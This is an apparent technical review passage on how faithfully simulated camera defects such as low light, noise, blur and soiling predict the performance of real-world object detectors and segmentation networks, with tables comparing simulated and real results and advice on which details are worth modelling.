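Training on simulated camera defects can also improve a network by compensating for other faults in the synthetic images. Hofmeijer and colleagues list the sensor as one cause of the gap between synthetic and real images, along with the objects, surroundings, background and scene composition. A network that has learned to cope with blur and odd colours may also cope better with poorly rendered cars.

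The street experiment by Elmquist and colleagues shows a conflict between testing and training. Matching the colours of Cityscapes made the game frames a slightly better test for a network trained on real streets. But when they trained a new network on the matched frames, the gap between its results in simulation and on real streets widened. They attribute this to a loss of variety. Closely imitating one camera is necessary for testing that camera, but it removes the variation from which a network learns to handle other images.

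### Ranking models and predicting failure rates

Suppose a company tests four detectors on simulated dark images, then photographs real dark streets and tests them again, with these invented results:

| Detector | Pedestrians missed in simulation | Pedestrians missed with the real camera |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 11% |
| B | 4% | 12% |
| C | 6% | 13% |
| D | 8% | 14% |

The correlation is 1, because the real failure rate is always 10 percentage points plus half the simulated one. The simulation is therefore an excellent guide for choosing a detector. But if the safety limit is 5%, A and B pass in simulation and all four detectors fail in reality. Adding a constant to one set of results, or multiplying it by a positive factor, changes the failure rates but not the correlation.

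*Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* tested segmentation networks in 26 combinations of design and feature extractor to compare simulated corruptions with the real ones in ACDC. Every *ImageNet-C* effect was set to severity level 3. The table shows how closely the networks' mIoU on simulated images correlated with their mIoU on real ones.

| Simulated condition | Real condition | Correlation |
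|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 effects | All of ACDC | 0.76 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.27 |

If a tester fits a straight line through the networks' results and uses it to predict a new network's real score, the typical error is √(1 − r²) times the standard deviation of the real scores, where r is the correlation. At a correlation of 0.76, this factor is 0.65, so if the real scores have a standard deviation of 8 points, the prediction is typically off by about 5. At a correlation of 0.27, the factor is 0.96, so the prediction is barely better than guessing the average.

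Fitting the line requires testing many networks on real photographs, and the line holds only for that camera, condition and severity level. The ACDC comparison used only one severity level, so it can't show which level corresponds to a real night. It also correlates total scores rather than drops in score, so part of the 0.76 may only reflect that good networks do well on most images.

The brightness effect in *ImageNet-C* makes pictures lighter, so it moves them away from night. Its low correlation with night is a good reason not to use it as a stand-in for darkness, but doesn't show that a proper simulation of underexposure would do as badly. With only about 26 networks, a true correlation anywhere between about −0.1 and 0.6 could also easily produce the observed 0.27.

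The other rows suggest that a simulated defect's name and appearance are unreliable guides to what it predicts. Simulated frost predicts the ranking in real fog better than simulated fog does. Simulated snow predicts the ranking in real snow well, although the two look different to a person. A realistic look is apparently neither necessary nor sufficient for a correct ranking. The study does not compare failure rates.

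### Low light, simulated crudely and in detail

A direct test of fidelity runs the same detector on a crude simulation of a defect, a detailed simulation of that defect, and real photographs that have it. The matched dark photographs of Pais and colleagues come closest to allowing this. The supplement to their paper compares four ways of darkening a raw image. The scores are percentages averaged over three runs.

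| Images | mAP | AP at IoU 0.5 | AP at IoU 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darkened only | 26 | 51 | 25 |
| Darkened, gain matched | 33 | 65 | 31 |
| Darkened, gain and noise matched | 31 | 62 | 29 |
| The same, with black level and read noise matched | 31 | 62 | 29 |
| Real dark photographs | 30 | 63 | 24 |

Matching the gain changed mAP by 7 points, and matching the noise changed it by 2. Adjusting the black level and read noise to the camera's setting made no further difference. Without matched gain, the simulation underestimates the detector's performance, and with matched gain but too little noise, it slightly overestimates it. The real scores vary by 2 to 4 points between runs, so the benefit of correct noise is small compared with the uncertainty.

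In the last column, the crudest simulation comes closest to the real photographs, at 25% against 24%. This is almost certainly a coincidence, since the same simulation is 12 points too low at an IoU of 0.5. The missing gain probably happens to lower the stricter score by about as much as the less accurate labels of real dark photographs do. A tester who looked only at that column would pick the worst of the four simulations.

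The gain also changes the kind of failure the test finds. In the earlier experiment with 500 brightly lit people, the detector found nobody once the images were darkened below 3.5 electrons per pixel. Pais and colleagues repeated the experiment, raising the gain in step with the darkening, as automatic exposure would.

| Electrons per pixel | mAP, gain unchanged (%) | mAP, gain raised (%) |
|---|---|---|
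| 965 | 29 | 29 |
| 101 | 23 | 28 |
| 25 | 15 | 27 |
| 11 | 6 | 24 |
| 3 | 0 | 20 |

In one simulation, the detector stops detecting objects in the dark, while in the other it loses about a third of its score. The real drop at 3 electrons is probably between the two, because these images needed a gain around 2,000 times the original, which many cameras can't reach.

At moderately low light, results on real photographs are closer to those from the simulation with raised gain (the second column) than to those from the one with unchanged gain. The paper's text reports fewer than 100 people below 100 electrons per pixel, but one of its tables lists about 500 correct detections in each of three ranges below that level. If the table is right, there was far more real evidence about dim light than the text suggests. In those three ranges, the detector scored between 31% and 33% on real photographs,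 about the same as in bright light. It scored around 27% with simulated raised gain, and between 15% and 23% over most of the range with unchanged gain. The people in the real and simulated images differ in size and pose, so the gap of a few points between the real photographs and the raised-gain simulation may have nothing to do with the camera.

The experiment compares average scores for different people, so it can't show whether the detailed simulation also hides the same people that real bad light would. Testing that would require the object-by-object comparison described in the previous section, with the same people photographed in good and bad light.

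For most other defects, such tests are hard to find. Becker and colleagues observe that studies based on the physics of cameras usually lack a common framework linking them to the simpler benchmarks, and few researchers run both versions of a defect on the same detector. Developers of recent simulators instead compare simulated output with real measurements. *DiffPhysCam* (2025) reproduces the dark corners, exposure changes and noise of a real camera's photographs. Jungerman and colleagues simulated an event camera, whose pixels report only changes in brightness, and came within 6% of the real number of events. They note that when they started from ordinary video, some errors came from the camera that recorded it.

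### Where detail pays

The table combines these results with those for the individual defects. The "Real check" column lists the best comparison with a real camera, which is often too weak to justify the advice in the other columns.

| Defect | Detail worth adding | Detail that can often wait | Real check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lens distortion | Any reasonable curve for the actual lens, with labels moved to match | The last per cent of accuracy | Detector, one laboratory |
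| Wrong colours or tone | The actual camera's white balance and tone curve | The demosaicing method, for finished pictures | Detector and segmentation network, in good light |
| Wrong exposure | Gain, metering, and clipping before the tone curve | Small corrections to the black level, except in near darkness | Detector, one camera |
| Noise | Calibrated noise for night tests | Almost any noise model for daylight pictures that are then shrunk | Detector, one camera |
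| Motion blur | Centred labels, and noise added after the blur | The exact path of the camera | Mostly deblurring networks |
| Rolling shutter | Row times, for depth estimation and for exact boxes | The lean of slow or distant pedestrians | Pixels only |
| Lens blur | The lens's own PSF, for a choice between similar models or a loss in points | A very fine grid of PSFs | Sharpness on test charts |
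| Soiling | The distance from the dirt to the lens, and scattered light | The outline of specks smaller than the lens opening | Segmentation networks, still scenes |
| Broken hardware | The right injection point and duration | Precise strength, when the fault destroys the image anyway | None with a detector |

Lens distortion, colour and gain come first because they change every object in the picture and take only an afternoon to measure with a test chart and a few exposures. For soiling, anyone can measure the distance from the lens to the dirty glass with a ruler, and in *CLP* this distance changed the score behind mud by more than a third.

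An engineer can also test how much detail her own detector needs. She runs a simple and a detailed simulation of the defect on the same scenes with the same random seeds, then lists the objects that the detector misses in only one of them. If the list is almost empty, the simple version is enough for that detector. If 15 out of 200 pedestrians are on it, the detail matters, but comparing two simulations can't show which is right. She needs the real camera for that, and 15 scenes are few enough to stage on a test track.
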